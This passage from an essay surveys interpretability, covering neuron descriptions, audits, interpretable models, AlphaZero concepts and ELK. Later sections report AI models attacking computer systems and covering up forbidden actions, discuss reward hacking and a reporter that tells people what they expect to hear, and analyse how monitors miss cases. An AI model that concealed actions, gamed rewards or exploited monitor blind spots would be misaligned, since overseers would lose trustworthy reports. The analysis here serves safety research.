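Cammarata recalls two results from 2023 that seemed to show most neurons had no readable description. Researchers at Anthropic scored neurons in a small language model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata's recent estimate of about 90% for Qwen3-32B comes from a different model and measure, so we can't tell how much of the increase comes from better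 searching. But Cammarata credits better tools as well as newer models. If better tools explain even part of the increase, some neurons had readable descriptions in 2023 that the tools missed.

Whether a short description exists also depends on the vocabulary, and adding a word may make one possible.

### Audits, proofs and repairs

Suppose a lender's model rejects 10 of 1,000 loan applications only because of the applicant's postcode. An explanation that omits postcodes but is otherwise exact agrees with the model on 990 applications, or 99%. The ten it gets wrong are the cases that an auditor looking for discrimination needs to find. Without an explanation, the auditor would have to test the model directly, perhaps by changing the postcodes and running the applications again, but might skip that test if given an explanation that is 99% faithful.

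A description with errors can still help if people treat it as a lead. Natural language autoencoders produce false claims, but their output also led researchers to an explanation for a model's answers in Russian, which a search of the training data confirmed.

Formal verification is less forgiving. Suppose someone proves that a car stops whenever its "pedestrian" concept is on. If the car fails to stop, the concept must have been off, so

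P(car doesn't stop | pedestrian) ≤ P(concept is off | pedestrian).

If the concept misses 2% of pedestrians, the proof guarantees that the car stops for at least 98% of them. If the concept extractor has learned a reasoning shortcut and reports every pedestrian as a red light, it misses 100% of pedestrians, and the proof guarantees nothing about them, though the car may still stop for them all. Without a description of the concepts, nobody could have stated the property to prove, which is inconvenient but doesn't produce a false certificate.

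Correcting a model is different because each repair also tests the description behind it. If engineers remove a feature that they think causes an error and the error remains, they know their description was wrong or incomplete. Without any description, they can retrain the model on corrected examples, but they won't know how far the correction extends beyond them. A wrong description is worse than none only when the repair passes every available test and fails later, as could happen to the engineers who moved a car's concept extractor into an ambulance.

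### Models that need no translation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should avoid the problem by building interpretable models from the start. In Rudin's view, an explanation that matched a black box completely could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong somewhere. If the two agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a user can't tell which.

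Even an explanation that predicts every output can misdescribe how the model works. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model could use race to imitate COMPAS even if COMPAS itself doesn't use race.

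COMPAS also provides Rudin's main evidence that black boxes are often unnecessary. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had similar error rates. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising

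(share of people misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, for example, a fourth rule would have to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding.

COMPAS, by contrast, needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being mistyped, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Rudin adds that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. If so, a faithful description already exists but is a trade secret.

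Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more computation and expertise to build, and that companies may earn less from them.

The dilemma leaves out explanations that are incomplete but not wrong. For example, sound rules for a graph neural network may leave some of its predictions unexplained, which is better than explaining them falsely.

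The evidence from COMPAS also comes from data whose features already have meanings. Ages and prior offences come from records, so no network has to learn what they are. An interpretable driving model would first need a reliable "pedestrian" concept, and designers can't ensure that it has one just by naming it. Rudin claims equal accuracy mainly for structured data with meaningful features. For computer vision, Rudin argues only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. The proposed ban applies only where an equally good interpretable model exists, and nobody has one for tasks such as writing software or holding a conversation.

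### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. It argues that people therefore need new words, or neologisms, both for machine concepts that no existing word fits and for human concepts that machines lack.

One demonstration of the idea adds new words to a language model's vocabulary and trains only their vectors, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One word stands for a human idea of how long an answer should be, and another for a human idea of variety. Using these words in a prompt produces answers with the desired length or variety. A third word stands for the model's own standard of a good answer, and people can use it to find out which kinds of answers meet that standard.

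New words may not be strictly necessary, because a long description in existing words might express what no single word does. Hewitt and colleagues concede this, but compare it to having to describe a house every time one wants to mention it. A new word saves more the more often people use it, and saves nothing if the concept comes up only once. If a concept takes 200 words to describe and comes up 50 times, describing it each time takes 10,000 words, while defining a new word once and then using it 50 times takes 250.

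Another objection is that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway, but Hewitt and colleagues expect machines that surpass people to use concepts that people don't yet have. Some would rather map every circuit in a network. Hewitt and colleagues reply that biologists have mapped every neural connection in the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand its behaviour from the map.

A new word lets people refer to a concept but doesn't explain it, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who learns the word for the model's standard of a good answer still has to work out from examples what that standard is. But the word does discourage people from wrongly assuming that the model's concept matches a human one. OpenAI researchers once found a neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call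 its concept sentiment_M, with M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment. This helps in an audit because it replaces a description that may be wrong with an open question.

### Learning a concept without a name

People may also be able to learn a machine's concept without having a word for it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person.

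They looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal vectors that could account for a planned series of moves, favouring directions with few non-zero entries. They kept a direction only if it passed two tests:

1. Another AI agent could learn the concept from example positions and use it to choose moves.
2. Vectors from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the direction more accurately than vectors from human games could.

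The second test removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first, leaving ones that human play probably doesn't contain.

Four leading grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then took part in a three-phase study. They solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each, studied AlphaZero's preferred moves in the same puzzles, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of puzzles.

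| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's moves | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king's defences, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's four plans for that concept at first, and two afterwards.

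This is encouraging but limited evidence that people can learn an unnamed concept from examples. The fourth grandmaster improved by a single puzzle, and the new puzzles may have been easier. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's moves on unrelated positions, so the grandmasters may have picked up its general style, such as valuing space over material, instead of the particular concepts. One grandmaster apparently didn't learn one of the concepts, having found the right move for it before the lesson and missed it afterwards. However, the scores may understate what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

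Schut and colleagues chose top players partly because new concepts are easiest to learn when they lie just beyond what someone already knows. Few auditors will have comparable expertise in the model they are examining. An auditor who learned a concept this way might recognise it in new cases but would still find it hard to state in a report or proof.

### A translator or a simulator of human beliefs?

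In chess, AlphaZero's choice provides an answer to check against. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers what happens when nobody can check the answer. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond. A predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each series of actions, and the system carries out the actions whose forecast looks best to people. Some actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the picture looks fine even though the diamond is gone. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state.

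The proposal is to train a "reporter" that reads this state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can supply correct answers only for scenes they understand, so the reporter trains on those. Two very different reporters would do well:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's state into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack".
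- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video, and gives that answer.

On 10,000 scenes that people understand fully, the translator and the simulator give the same answers, so training favours neither. If people mislabel 100 of the scenes, the simulator reproduces the mistakes and scores 100%, while the translator scores 99%, so training favours the simulator. When the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the translator reports it, but the simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

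As with a reasoning shortcut, the labels don't determine what the model learns. More varied sums would remove the digit-addition shortcuts, but people can't label the scenes that would separate the two reporters. The resulting descriptions would be wrong in the cases where auditors most need accurate ones.

One suggested remedy was to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter could list the situations consistent with the video and pick one using the internal state as a random seed. Its answers would then depend on the state without translating it.

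These are arguments about what could happen. Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a training method fails, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. They also assume a predictor with a much tidier structure than a real network, although they expect that a messier structure would, if anything, make honest reporting harder.

Natural language autoencoders avoid part of this problem because their main training rewards reconstruction rather than agreement with human answers. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that this training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations either. The warm start also used summaries that a language model wrote from the text alone, which is close to simulating what a reader would believe. If later training doesn't fully correct those summaries, the description will contain a reader's guess about the model.

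### Relying on partial translations

Anthropic's interpretability team no longer has a complete account of a model's mechanisms as its main aim. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such an account has proved difficult to produce, and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has proved easier. Anthropic already uses such translations in monitors for its deployed models, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

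One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also needs to explain incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making AI safe.

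The best argument for partial translations is that monitoring a model may require answering only one question. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating on the task). A simple probe can detect this signal while the model is running, and people can act on the warning without a complete description of the model.

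But even a good monitor is hard to rely on when the events it looks for are rare. Suppose 100 of a million transcripts contain serious misbehaviour, and a monitor catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags about 10,080 transcripts, of which 80 are real cases. This greatly helps investigators, who have far fewer transcripts to check. It is much less helpful to someone who needs to know that an unflagged transcript is safe, because the monitor misses 20 real cases.

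A partial translation may also leave out more than its score suggests. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, made this point about sparse autoencoders, which are trained to separate a network's vectors into individual features. Replacing a language model's vectors with an autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's prediction error by a seemingly small amount, but Bushnaq estimated that the model then performed like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. An autoencoder could miss half of the features, or even 90%, with only a small rise in error. These figures are for the autoencoders of 2024, but the same caution applies to the reconstruction scores of newer methods.

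Most tests also use familiar kinds of input. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire's work on readable neurons, says the field originally hoped to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone encountered it, even in models nobody had built yet. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may not hold in the unusual situations where new behaviour appears. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

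Combining monitors helps only if they miss different cases. Two monitors that each miss 20% of serious cases would together miss 4% if their mistakes were independent, but still 20% if they missed the same cases. A natural language autoencoder and a second monitor built from the same model may well miss the same cases.
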